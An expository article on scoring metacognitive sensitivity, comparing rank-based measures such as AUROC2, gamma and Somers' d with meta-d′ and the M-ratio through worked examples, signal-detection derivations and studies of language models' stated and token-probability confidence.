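# AUROC and other rank-based measures of confidence discrimination, compared with meta-d′ efficiency scores

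## Confidence, task performance and the scores that relate them

Metacognition is the monitoring of one's own thinking. Psychologists most often measure one part of it, the link between confidence and accuracy. A participant answers many questions and rates their confidence after each one, and the researcher measures how closely higher ratings go with correct answers. Researchers now use the same procedure with language models. Two kinds of score are common. AUROC2, the area under the type 2 ROC curve, depends only on the order of the ratings. Efficiency scores, the best known of which is the M-ratio, also account for how well the participant did on the questions.

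Suppose Ana and Ben answer the same 100 questions. Each gets 80 right and reports high confidence on 75 answers and low confidence on the other 25.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, correct | 70 | 10 |
| Ana, wrong | 5 | 15 |
| Ben, correct | 60 | 20 |
| Ben, wrong | 15 | 5 |

Someone who rechecked only Ana's 25 low-confidence answers would find 15 of her 20 errors. If they did the same for Ben, they would find 5 errors, the number expected from 25 answers picked at random.

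The type 1 task is to answer the questions, and the type 2 task is to judge, through the confidence rating, whether one's own answer was correct. A correct answer given with high confidence is a type 2 hit, and a wrong answer given with high confidence is a type 2 false alarm. Ana had high confidence in 70 of her 80 correct answers and 5 of her 20 wrong ones, so her type 2 hit rate is 0.875 and her false-alarm rate is 0.25. For Ben both rates are 0.75, so his confidence carries no information about which of his answers are right.

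Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish three properties that are easily confused. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates correct from wrong answers, whatever the cause. Ana has considerable sensitivity and Ben has none. Metacognitive bias is the tendency to report high or low confidence overall, and Ana and Ben are equal on this measure, with 75 high ratings each. A very shy participant might rate every answer low and seem to lack insight, when the problem was how they used the scale. Metacognitive efficiency is sensitivity relative to what task performance would allow.

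Sensitivity also differs from calibration, the match between average confidence and average accuracy. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, describes a hypothetical language model that reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding errors because it never varies. Another model reports 95% when right and 60% when wrong, with 80% accuracy. It is overconfident on average, yet a user can tell from the ratings which answers to trust.

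Efficiency becomes important when people differ in how well they do the task. Someone who guesses every answer on a two-choice test will get about half of them right by luck, and even with perfect insight could not tell which ones. Most tests produce some guesses, and hard tests produce more. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, uses this to explain why AUROC2, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, falls as task performance falls, even for an observer with perfect self-knowledge. A low AUROC2 may therefore result from poor insight or from a hard test. Experimenters can adjust the difficulty until everyone performs equally well. Where that is impossible, they can instead use a model of how much sensitivity each level of performance permits, and meta-d′ is derived from such a model.

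### d′ and the criterion

The model comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer rather than the other. *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) describes it for a task with two kinds of stimulus, S1 and S2. For example, S1 could be a striped patch that tilts left and S2 one that tilts right. Each patch produces an internal response in the observer, a single number x, which varies from trial to trial because perception is noisy. Over many trials, the values of x form two bell curves, one for each tilt, with the same standard deviation. The distance between their means, in standard deviations, is d′. If zero is midway between the means, they lie at −d′/2 and +d′/2.

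The observer answers "right" whenever x exceeds a cut-off, the criterion c. The hit rate is the share of right-tilted patches that get the answer "right", and the false-alarm rate is the share of left-tilted patches that get it. Both quantities follow from these two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Suppose the observer sees 100 patches of each kind and answers "right" to 84 of the right-tilted ones and 16 of the left-tilted ones. Then d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2 and c is 0. The experimenter then asks the observer to answer "right" only when the tilt is obvious. Hits drop to 69 and false alarms to 7. The z-values become roughly 0.5 and −1.5, so d′ is still about 2 but c rises to about 0.5. Percent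 correct falls from 84 to 81, although the observer sees the patches as well as before.

### From d′ to meta-d′ and the M-ratio

The model represents confidence with extra cut-offs on the same axis. The further x lies from c, the more likely the answer is to be right, so an observer can report high confidence whenever x passes a second cut-off beyond c on the side of the chosen answer. An ideal observer here is one that rates confidence using only the evidence that produced the answer, with no added noise.

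For such an observer the type 2 hit and false-alarm rates follow from d′, c and the confidence threshold. In an example that Maniscalco and Lau work through, d′ is 2, c is 0 and the confidence thresholds lie at −1 and +1. Among right-tilted patches, x exceeds 0 on 84% of trials and exceeds 1 on 50%. The type 2 hit rate for the answer "right" is therefore 0.50 divided by 0.84, or 0.59. Among left-tilted patches, x exceeds 0 on 15.9% of trials and exceeds 1 on 2.3%, which gives a type 2 false-alarm rate of 0.14. By symmetry the rates for the answer "left" are the same. Moving the thresholds in or out, with d′ and c held still, traces the whole type 2 ROC curve, the plot of type 2 hit rate against type 2 false-alarm rate. The same arithmetic gives a different curve for an ideal observer whose d′ is 1:

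| Distance of confidence thresholds from c | Type 2 hit rate, d′ = 2 | Type 2 false-alarm rate, d′ = 2 | Type 2 hit rate, d′ = 1 | Type 2 false-alarm rate, d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Every value of d′ has its own ideal curve, and the curves do not overlap, so a researcher can infer a d′ from confidence ratings. Suppose a participant's answers give d′ = 2 and c = 0, and the participant reports high confidence on 59% of correct answers and 36% of wrong ones. An ideal observer with d′ = 2 who reported high confidence on 59% of correct answers would do so on only 14% of wrong ones. The point (0.36, 0.59) lies instead on the ideal curve for d′ = 1. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the participant's confidence ratings, so here it is 1.

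A four-level rating scale gives three data points for each of the two answers, and with real data a single ideal curve rarely passes through all of them. Maniscalco and Lau therefore count how often each rating occurs for each combination of stimulus and answer, then use a computer to search for the meta-d′ and confidence thresholds that make those counts most probable.

Meta-d′ and d′ are in the same units, so their ratio, meta-d′/d′ (the M-ratio), compares the evidence reflected in the confidence ratings with the evidence used for the answers. The participant above has an M-ratio of 0.5. Fleming and Lau interpret a value of 1 as the theoretical ideal and a value of 0.7 as 70% efficiency, with 30% of the evidence lost before the rating. Researchers can instead use the difference, meta-d′ − d′, which avoids the extreme values that the ratio can take when d′ is small.

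Maniscalco and Lau tested the fitting procedure on ten million simulated trials. They set d′ to 2 and had the simulated observer rate confidence from a noisier copy of the evidence, with the added noise having the same standard deviation as the evidence. The fitted meta-d′ was 1.07, giving an M-ratio of just over one half. They call meta-d′ "descriptive but not explanatory" because other mechanisms could have produced the same loss. They also consider meta-d′ useful without dividing it by d′, as a measure of how well people tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Two people who both have a meta-d′ of 1 do this equally well. If one has a d′ of 1 and the other a d′ of 2, however, their M-ratios are 1 and 0.5, because the second person's confidence ratings reflect only half the sensitivity available from the task.

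### Assumptions behind the fit

Meta-d′ needs a task with two alternatives, because d′ is a distance between two distributions. A question such as "Who wrote this novel?" has no S1 and no S2. In an earlier version of the same study, Cacioli used the M-ratio for language models by treating the correctness of the answer as the stimulus and the level of confidence as the response. Both d′ and meta-d′ were then calculated from the same table, so their ratio stayed close to 1 by construction. Cacioli withdrew the measure for open-ended questions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) states the same restriction. AUROC2 does not have this restriction, because it requires only that each answer be right or wrong and have a confidence rating.

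The standard fit also assumes that the two bell curves have equal spread. If right-tilted patches produced more variable evidence than left-tilted ones, confidence would separate correct from incorrect answers better after one answer than after the other. A real difference in metacognition between the two answers would produce much the same pattern. Maniscalco and Lau simulated data from each account and found that the other account could fit them well. On *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, the web page that distributes the software, Maniscalco advises users to assume equal variance for most purposes. The exception is an experiment that measures the spread without confidence ratings, for instance by changing how often each stimulus appears or how much each answer pays.

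The ideal observer in the comparison should also have about the same response bias, or lean towards one answer, as the participant, but there are several ways to define equal bias when d′ changes. Maniscalco and Lau hold the relative criterion, c′ = c/d′, fixed, which is a reasonable choice but still a convention. For example, if d′ = 3 and c = 1, then c′ is one third. If d′ falls to 1, the mean of the S2 curve moves in from 1.5 to 0.5. Keeping c at 1 would put the criterion well beyond that mean, and fixing the likelihood ratio at the criterion would push it out to 3. Keeping c′ at one third puts it at 0.33, still between the centre and the mean.

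Because meta-d′ is fitted to the ratings for the two answers separately, it can disagree with AUROC2 about a participant even when d′ is the same for everybody. Suppose the earlier observer, with d′ = 2, c = 0 and confidence thresholds at ±1, shifts those thresholds to −1.5 and 0.76. The observer now reports high confidence less often after "left" and more often after "right". Over all trials together, the type 2 false-alarm rate remains 0.14 while the type 2 hit rate falls from 0.59 to 0.54. Meta-d′ does not change, since the ratings for each answer still follow the ideal curve, but a score computed from the pooled trials, as AUROC2 usually is, can fall. Maniscalco and Lau leave open whether using the scale unevenly for the two answers should count as a loss of sensitivity.

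Difficulty also has to stay roughly constant. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, describe a problem with staircase procedures, which make the task harder after right answers and easier after wrong ones to hold performance steady. Participants can use the changing difficulty as a cue, lowering their confidence rating when they notice that a trial is hard, and this inflates the M-ratio.

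### Two traditions of measurement

Treating confidence as a second detection task goes back to Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner (1959), who distinguished the two types of task and applied the ROC curve to the type 2 judgment. Each level of the rating scale serves in turn as the cutoff between high and low confidence, and each cutoff adds a point to the curve. AUROC2 is the area under the curve.

In memory research, participants judged whether they would later recognise an answer they could not currently recall. Nelson (1984), in *A comparison of current measures of the accuracy of feeling-of-knowing predictions*, reviewed eight ways of scoring such judgments and favoured gamma, Goodman and Kruskal's rank correlation, which compares pairs of items, leaves out tied pairs and does not assume normal distributions. According to Vuorre and Metcalfe, gamma appealed to Nelson partly because it seemed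 in theory independent of task performance, so researchers wanted a performance-free measure long before meta-d′. *Measuring Memory and Metamemory* (2008) credits Nelson's review with making gamma the standard index for judgments of learning, in which people predict what they will remember. Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, cite a count by Masson and Rotello: of 64 articles on metacognition published between 2000 and 2008 in a selection of journals, half had followed Nelson's advice. Masson and Rotello argued against using gamma because, in their simulations, it shifted with the tendency to use high or low ratings, so a difference in bias between two groups could be mistaken for a difference in insight.

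An obvious repair was to put the type 2 hit and false-alarm rates into the formula for d′. Kunimoto and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind in 2001, but it is unsound because the formula requires the evidence behind correct answers and the evidence behind wrong answers to form two bell curves of equal spread. Galvin, Podd, Drga and Whitmore showed in 2003 that this is impossible if the type 1 evidence itself forms two such curves. Cutting those curves at the criterion and sorting the pieces into right and wrong answers leaves lopsided, unequal distributions. They also proved that AUROC2 depends on both d′ and the type 1 criterion. The same mathematics also gives the best type 2 curve that any given type 1 performance allows.

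Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, built meta-d′ on that result. They first applied it to a visual task in which participants chose between two intervals, and found metacognitive sensitivity close to the ideal but significantly below it. Barrett and colleagues then analysed the measure mathematically and found it stable under changes in the decision and confidence thresholds, except in relatively extreme cases. In a 2014 review, Fleming and Lau called meta-d′ the best measure of metacognitive sensitivity then available and defined efficiency as its value relative to d′. Ten years later, Katyal and Fleming described the M-ratio (meta-d′/d′) as a gold standard, widely used in brain imaging and in studies of whether insight in one domain carries over to another.

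Evidence has weakened the case that the M-ratio is independent of task performance. Guggenmos tested the main measures on data from 6,912 people and found that none, including the M-ratio, was fully independent of d′. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on six large datasets and concluded that none is perfect. Research on language models now uses the M-ratio too. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) adopts the type 1 and type 2 framework, explains the ratio as the share of available information that the confidence judgment uses, and acknowledges the challenges to the ratio's independence.

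The choice of score matters little for Ana and Ben because they answered equally well. Ana's AUROC2 is 0.81 and Ben's is 0.5, which is chance level. The choice is harder when participants differ in d′, when d′ is so low that dividing meta-d′ by it magnifies measurement error, or when the questions are open-ended and d′ is undefined. These cases raise the question of when AUROC2 can be used in place of the normalised score.

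## How AUROC2 is computed from the order of confidence ratings

Suppose a participant answers ten questions and rates their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. Six answers are correct, with ratings of 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1. Four are wrong, with ratings of 3, 2, 1 and 1. A researcher can compute AUROC2 from these ratings by drawing a curve or by counting pairs, and both methods always give the same number.

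### Sweeping a threshold

Fleming and Lau draw the type 2 ROC curve by moving the boundary between high and low confidence through the rating levels. If only a rating of 4 counts as high, two of the six correct answers and none of the wrong ones are high-confidence, which gives one point on the curve. Lower boundaries give the other points.

| Ratings that count as high | Type 2 hit rate | Type 2 false-alarm rate |
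|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0/4 = 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| all | 1 | 1 |

The researcher plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate and joins the points with straight lines, starting from (0, 0). The area under the line is the sum of the areas of vertical strips, each equal to the strip's width times the average of the hit rates at its two edges. Here the areas are 0.25 × 0.50, 0.25 × 0.75 and 0.50 × 0.917, which add up to 0.77.

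A rating scale has one fewer threshold than it has levels (Muschelli, 2019, *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*), so a scale with only "high" and "low" has a single threshold. The area is then (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate)/2. Ana's hit rate of 0.875 and false-alarm rate of 0.25 give the 0.81 reported earlier.

### Counting pairs

AUROC2 can also be computed without a curve, by pairing each of the 6 correct answers with each of the 4 wrong ones and checking which answer in each of the 24 pairs has the higher rating.

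| Rating of the correct answer | Wrong answers rated lower | Wrong answers rated the same | Wrong answers rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 5 | 3 |

The correct answer has the higher rating in 16 pairs. Adding half a point for each of the 5 ties gives 18.5, and 18.5/24 = 0.77. The 18.5 is the Mann–Whitney statistic, U, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. U can also be calculated from ranks alone. When all ten ratings are ranked from lowest to highest, with tied ratings given their average rank, the ranks of the six correct answers add up to 39.5. Subtracting 21, the smallest total that six ranks can have, leaves 18.5.

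Dividing the ROC plot into a grid six cells high and four cells wide, with one cell for each pair, shows why the area equals the pair count. The strip for the wrong answer rated 3 is one cell wide. Two correct answers have higher ratings, so two cells in the strip lie wholly under the line. Two more correct answers are tied with it, and the sloping line cuts that block of two cells in half. The area under the line in this strip is therefore 3 cells. The strips for the wrong answers rated 2 and 1 add 4.5 and 11 cells, for a total of 18.5. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), which deals with credit ratings, proves the equality for any number of rating levels.

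The half point for a tie comes from joining the points on the curve with straight lines. Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, define the curve this way and interpret the half point as breaking ties at random. A stepped curve would count all ties as wins or all as losses, giving the example a score of 0.88 or 0.67. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), however, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, describe steps as the default for AUROC. The choice makes no difference when no correct answer shares a rating with a wrong one, but researchers using a four-point scale should state which rule they used.

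Both methods need at least one correct and one wrong answer. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), one model made no errors on 108 forced-choice questions, so its AUROC2 was undefined, although its confidence varied with the strength of the evidence.

### Somers' d and gamma

AUROC2 ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to correctness. Many researchers prefer a correlation-like scale from −1 to 1, which they can get by doubling AUROC2 and subtracting 1. The result is Somers' d, the number of wins minus the number of losses, divided by the number of pairs. In the example, it is (16 − 3)/24 = 0.54.

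Gamma has the same numerator but leaves the ties out of the denominator, so it is 13/19 = 0.68. The two measures would be equal without ties, but ties make gamma further from zero than the other measure, and the gap grows with the number of ties.

In *New improved gamma*, Higham and Higham (2018) propose keeping gamma but estimating it as 2·AUROC2 − 1, where AUROC2 is the area under the ROC curve with its points joined by straight lines. This estimate is therefore the same as Somers' d. They argue that supporters of gamma and supporters of ROC curves have long disagreed about how to estimate the same quantity, the value gamma would have on a scale so fine that no two ratings were equal.

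Higham and Higham tested both estimates in 36 simulations, each with 100,000 virtual participants who rated 50 correct and 50 wrong answers. The evidence for each kind of answer followed a bell curve. The simulations varied the distance between the curves (0.5 or 2 standard deviations), their relative spread, the number of scale points (6, 10 or 101) and the tendency to give high or low ratings. Because they had chosen the curves, Higham and Higham could calculate the true value exactly.

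The usual formula for gamma generally gave values that were too high, while the ROC-based estimate was generally too low. Both became more accurate as the rating scale became finer. The ROC-based estimate was closer to the true value in 31 of the 36 simulations. Four of the five exceptions combined distributions of unequal spread with a tendency to give high ratings. In those four, no data points fell on the most curved part of the ROC curve, so the straight line drawn across it cut off much of the area.

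The size of these errors depends on the assumed bell curves, which the proof by Galvin and colleagues gives reason to doubt. Higham and Higham acknowledge that researchers know little about the true shapes. But the ROC-based estimate is too low for any ROC curve that bows outward, because the straight lines between points fall below the curve.

Nelson objected that the area under the curve is too variable to use with the one or two dozen answers per person that were typical of memory experiments. Higham and Higham reran their simulations with 20 answers per participant. The ROC-based estimate varied less between participants than gamma when confidence discriminated poorly and more when it discriminated well, so they found no reason to reject the estimate for its variability.

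They recommend the ROC-based estimate in general, and advise researchers to draw the ROC curve before choosing a score because it reveals biased use of the scale. They also advise against the usual adjustments to hit and false-alarm rates of 0 or 1. Measures such as d′ need those adjustments because z is infinite at 0 and 1, but the area under the curve can be computed without them. They suggest collecting ratings on a 0–100 scale or with an on-screen slider, although people given 101 options may still answer in multiples of ten.

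### Two changes that leave AUROC2 the same

AUROC2 stays the same under any strictly increasing rescaling of confidence, that is, any change of numbers that keeps higher ratings higher and equal ratings equal. If f is strictly increasing, then f(x) > f(y) exactly when x > y, and f(x) = f(y) exactly when x = y. Each pair therefore remains a win, tie or loss as before, so the pair count gives the same AUROC2.

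AUROC2 therefore contains no information about calibration. In the example, one third of the answers rated 1 are correct, as are half of those rated 2, two thirds of those rated 3 and all of those rated 4. Replacing the ratings with 33%, 50%, 67% and 100% would make the participant perfectly calibrated on these ten questions. If the replacements were 96%, 97%, 98% and 99% instead, average confidence would be 97%, although only 60% of the answers are right. AUROC2 is 0.77 in both cases. Gneiting and Walz describe the area under the ROC curve as a measure of potential predictive ability, and call for different methods to judge a score's actual value in use. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), a dataset of answers and confidence ratings from 33 language models, also distinguishes discrimination from calibration.

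Developers often correct an overconfident model with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of its confidence by a constant. This change is strictly increasing, so it can fix calibration without changing AUROC2, provided the same rescaling applies to every answer. If a participant uses the scale differently after answering "left" than after answering "right", pooling the ratings can change the order of correct and wrong answers. This is why the uneven thresholds in the previous section lowered the pooled score. The same can happen when a researcher pools ratings from several people who use the scale differently.

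AUROC2 also does not depend on the share of correct answers, provided that the distribution of ratings among correct answers and the distribution among wrong answers both stay fixed. Write c_k for the share of correct answers that have rating k, and w_k for the share of wrong answers that do. Then

AUROC2 = Σ_k w_k × (Σ_{j>k} c_j + ½ c_k)

The formula has no term for how many answers are correct. *HMeta-d*, which presents a Bayesian method for fitting meta-d′, likewise builds the type 2 ROC from the probability of each rating given that the answer was correct or wrong. If the example had three copies of each correct answer, accuracy would rise from 60% to 82%, but the pair count would become 55.5 out of 72, which is still 0.77. Other measures would change, such as the share of answers rated 3 or 4 that are correct, which would rise from 80% to 92%.

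The proviso holds, apart from sampling error, when a researcher discards a random half of the correct answers. It generally fails when easier questions raise accuracy, because they also change how confident people are in their right and wrong answers.

### Ties and coarse scales

Merging two rating levels makes unequal ratings equal, so it is not a strictly increasing change. Suppose the participant in the example could answer only "high" or "low", and answered "high" wherever they had given a 3 or 4. The count would be 12 wins, 10 ties and 2 losses. AUROC2 would fall from 0.77 to 0.71, while gamma would rise from 0.68 to 0.71.

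The result also depends on how confident the participant must be to say "high". A more cautious person with the same evidence might say "high" only for the answers rated 4, which gives 8 wins, 16 ties and no losses. AUROC2 drops to 0.67, but gamma reaches its maximum of 1, even though four of the six correct answers have the same rating as all the wrong ones. With few rating levels, AUROC2 can shift with a person's general tendency to report high confidence, although Fleming and Lau call it bias-free in theory. Tests on human data have measured the size of this shift.

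Higham and Higham show the effect on gamma with a larger example. A participant predicts, on a 0–100 scale, how likely they are to recall each of 50 words, and later recalls 30 of them. The researcher then groups the same predictions into ten, five or two bins. Their counts also give the other two measures:

| Number of bins | Tied pairs, out of 600 | Gamma | Somers' d | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
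| 10 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 36 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 160 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Going from ten bins to five makes little difference to AUROC2, but going to two lowers it by almost a tenth. Two studies with different scales could therefore report different AUROC2 values for people whose confidence is equally informative. When bins are merged, each pair of correct and incorrect trials that becomes tied counts as half a point, so AUROC2 falls if more of those pairs were wins than losses and rises if more were losses.

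### Verbal confidence in language models

A 0–100 scale has 101 levels, but language models use few of them. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions from three test sets and then state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The models used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

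AUROC still ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, so confidence ratings clustered on a few round numbers can separate right from wrong answers fairly well. Dai and Wang consider AUROC less sensitive to this clustering than calibration measures that sort confidence into bins. That is reasonable, but clustering also affects AUROC, because each pair of a right and a wrong answer with the same rating counts as half a point, whatever the model's internal evidence.

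Dai and Wang also varied the scale. When they raised its lower end to 60, the models' ratings stayed clustered near the top instead of spreading over the new range. M-ratios were highest on a 0–20 scale, at 0.95 for GPT-5.2 compared with 0.92 on the 0–100 scale. The M-ratio result is weak evidence about metacognition because of how they calculate the ratio. They compute d′ from confidence and correctness, much like the approach that Cacioli withdrew because it made the ratio circular. Their formula for meta-d′, z(type 2 hit rate) − z(type 2 false-alarm rate), is essentially the unsound measure that Kunimoto and colleagues proposed in 2001. They give AUROC only for the 0–100 scale, so we can't tell from their results whether a 0–20 scale also improves the ranking.

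Clustering can be more extreme in small models. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found 87–97% of ratings at the top of the scale and AUROC2 values between 0.53 and 0.68, which depended on the few remaining answers. For example, if a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and gives the top rating to all but 50 answers, its AUROC2 would be only 0.58 even if all 50 were wrong. If every answer gets the same rating, all pairs tie, so AUROC2 is exactly 0.5 and gamma is undefined.

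Clustering also limits the choice of thresholds for acting on the ratings. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) found that stated confidence offered between 1 and 13 usable thresholds across 25 combinations of model and test, even where it ranked cases well. In a film-review classification example from Merdjanovska and colleagues, rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left 97.9% accuracy on the rest. To reach 98%, the user had to reject 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between.

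### Token probabilities as a finer signal

The probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer give a finer measure of its confidence. Cacioli averages the log-probability over all the tokens in an answer, so that long answers don't score lower just because they are long, and calculates AUROC2 from these averages. This method works for open-ended questions and doesn't require the model to state its confidence as a number.

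Token probabilities tend to crowd near 0 and 1, but they can still take many distinct values. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) used the probability a model gave to the word "yes" when judging whether a solution to a mathematics problem was right. Between 68% and 96% of the values lay near one end of the range, yet each combination of model and test had between 137 and 1,686 distinct values. Because AUROC uses only order, it ranks 0.9995 above 0.9990 just as it ranks 0.9 above 0.2, unless rounding makes the values equal. Some exact ties remained, and one model had 418 distinct values for 4,883 answers. Commercial services usually reveal only the 20 or so most probable tokens, but this restriction changed AUROC by less than 0.0001.

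A finer signal does not necessarily rank answers better. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared several signals from the model Qwen3-32B, averaged over four classification tests:

| Confidence signal | Share of answers with one of the five most common values | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled answers | 100% | 0.573 |
| Probability of the answer token | 0% | 0.623 |
| Stated confidence | 92% | 0.661 |
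| Stated confidence, weighted by digit probabilities | 1% | 0.670 |

The last signal replaced each digit of the stated number with an average over all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each. This raised the number of distinct values from at most 12 per test to at least 630, but AUROC rose by only 0.009. A tie already counts as half a point, the average result of breaking it at random, so breaking ties raises AUROC only if the finer order carries information about which answers are right. The answer-token probability had almost no ties but still ranked answers less well than the model's stated confidence.

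Other comparisons have produced different results. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews studies that disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is the better signal, and shows that the result can change with the measurement procedure even when the model's answers are the same.

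## How AUROC2 depends on d′

AUROC2 can be calculated without knowing d′, but it still rises with d′ among people with equally good insight. Calling AUROC2 independent of d′ is therefore correct only if it means that the calculation doesn't require d′.

An experimenter can calculate AUROC2 from only the confidence ratings and whether each answer was correct. Calculating d′ also requires a record of which patches tilted left and which tilted right, because the type 1 hit and false-alarm rates depend on the stimulus. The AUROC2 calculation does not assume normal distributions, and it divides only by the number of pairs of correct and wrong answers, which is a known count. Errors in estimating d′ therefore affect the M-ratio but not AUROC2.

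Nelson wanted independence in the second sense. He wrote, as quoted by Fleming and Lau, that "there should not be a built-in relation" between a measure of metacognition and overall memory performance. AUROC2 has such a relation because some correct responses are lucky guesses.

### Lucky guesses

Someone who guesses every answer, as in the earlier example, has an AUROC2 of about 0.5 however good their insight. Luck has a smaller effect when the participant knows some of the answers. Suppose Carla takes a two-choice test of 100 questions. She knows 60 answers, guesses the other 40 and can always tell which answers are guesses. Half her guesses are right, so she has 80 correct answers and 20 wrong. She reports high confidence on the 60 she knows and low confidence on the rest. Her type 2 hit rate is 60/80 and her false-alarm rate is zero, so her AUROC2 is 0.88. On a harder test she knows only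 20 answers and guesses 80, of which 40 are right. Her hit rate drops to 20/60 and her AUROC2 to 0.67, although her insight is perfect on both tests.

The size of the drop depends on how often a guess succeeds:

| Type of question | AUROC2 if Carla knows 60 of 100 | AUROC2 if Carla knows 20 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Four options | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Open-ended, where guesses never succeed | 1 | 1 |

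Lucky guesses are therefore much less of a problem with open-ended questions. AUROC2 can still vary with difficulty for other reasons, such as confidently held false beliefs, but there is no general rule for whether it rises or falls as questions get harder. When Cacioli tested four language models on two sets of open-ended questions, the more accurate models tended to have less informative confidence on one set but not on the other.

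### An unbiased ideal observer

Carla either knows an answer or guesses, whereas in signal detection theory evidence comes in degrees. The model gives an exact value of AUROC2 for each d′. Suppose an ideal observer judges equal numbers of left- and right-tilted patches. The criterion is at zero, midway between the two bell curves, and confidence rises smoothly with the distance of x from zero. The share of correct answers is then p = Φ(d′/2), where Φ, the inverse of z, gives the proportion of the standard normal curve below a given position.

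Pick one right-tilted and one left-tilted patch at random. The probability that the right-tilted patch produced the larger x is the area under the type 1 ROC curve, which plots the type 1 hit rate against the type 1 false-alarm rate. The difference between the two values of x follows a bell curve with mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so this area is Φ(d′/√2). The observer's answers to the two patches can combine in four ways:

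| Answers to the two patches | Probability | When the right-tilted patch has the larger x |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | p² | Always |
| Both wrong | (1 − p)² | Never |
| Both "right" | p(1 − p) | When the correct answer has the higher confidence |
| Both "left" | p(1 − p) | When the correct answer has the higher confidence |

In the third row, both values of x are above zero and the answer to the right-tilted patch is the correct one. The larger x is further from zero, so it comes with higher confidence. In the fourth row, both values are below zero and the answer to the right-tilted patch is wrong. If that patch has the larger x, its x is closer to zero, so the wrong answer has the lower confidence.

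In both rows, then, the right-tilted patch has the larger x exactly when confidence ranks the correct answer above the wrong one. The probability of that is AUROC2. It is the same for the two answers by symmetry, and also for all trials together. Adding up the rows gives

Φ(d′/√2) = p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC2

and solving for AUROC2 gives

AUROC2 = [Φ(d′/√2) − p²] / [2p(1 − p)]

For d′ = 2, p is 0.841 and the type 1 area is 0.921. Both answers are correct in 0.708 of the pairs. The remaining 0.213 of the area comes from pairs in which one answer is correct and the other wrong, with the same response to both patches. These make up 0.267 of all pairs, so AUROC2 is 0.213/0.267, or 0.80.

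| d′ | Share of correct answers | Type 1 area | AUROC2 of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

These values are for a continuous rating scale. On a four-level scale, defined by the three confidence thresholds used earlier to trace the ideal curves, the observer would score 0.65 at d′ = 1 and 0.78 at d′ = 2.

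AUROC2 rises with d′ because answers at the same distance from the criterion are more likely to be correct when d′ is higher. In this model, the log-odds that an answer is correct equal d′ times the distance of x from zero. When x is one standard deviation from zero, the answer is right 73% of the time if d′ is 1 and 88% of the time if d′ is 2. Answers with x close to zero are nearly guesses at any d′, but they become rarer as d′ rises.

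The effect is large enough that AUROC2 can be misleading about efficiency. The two people compared earlier, who share a meta-d′ of 1 but have d′ values of 1 and 2, would both have an AUROC2 of 0.66 if neither is biased, although their M-ratios are 1 and 0.5. AUROC2 can even rank people in the opposite order to their efficiency. Someone with a d′ of 3 and a meta-d′ of 2 has an AUROC2 of 0.80 and an M-ratio of 0.67, whereas an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 has a lower AUROC2, 0.66, but a higher M-ratio, 1.

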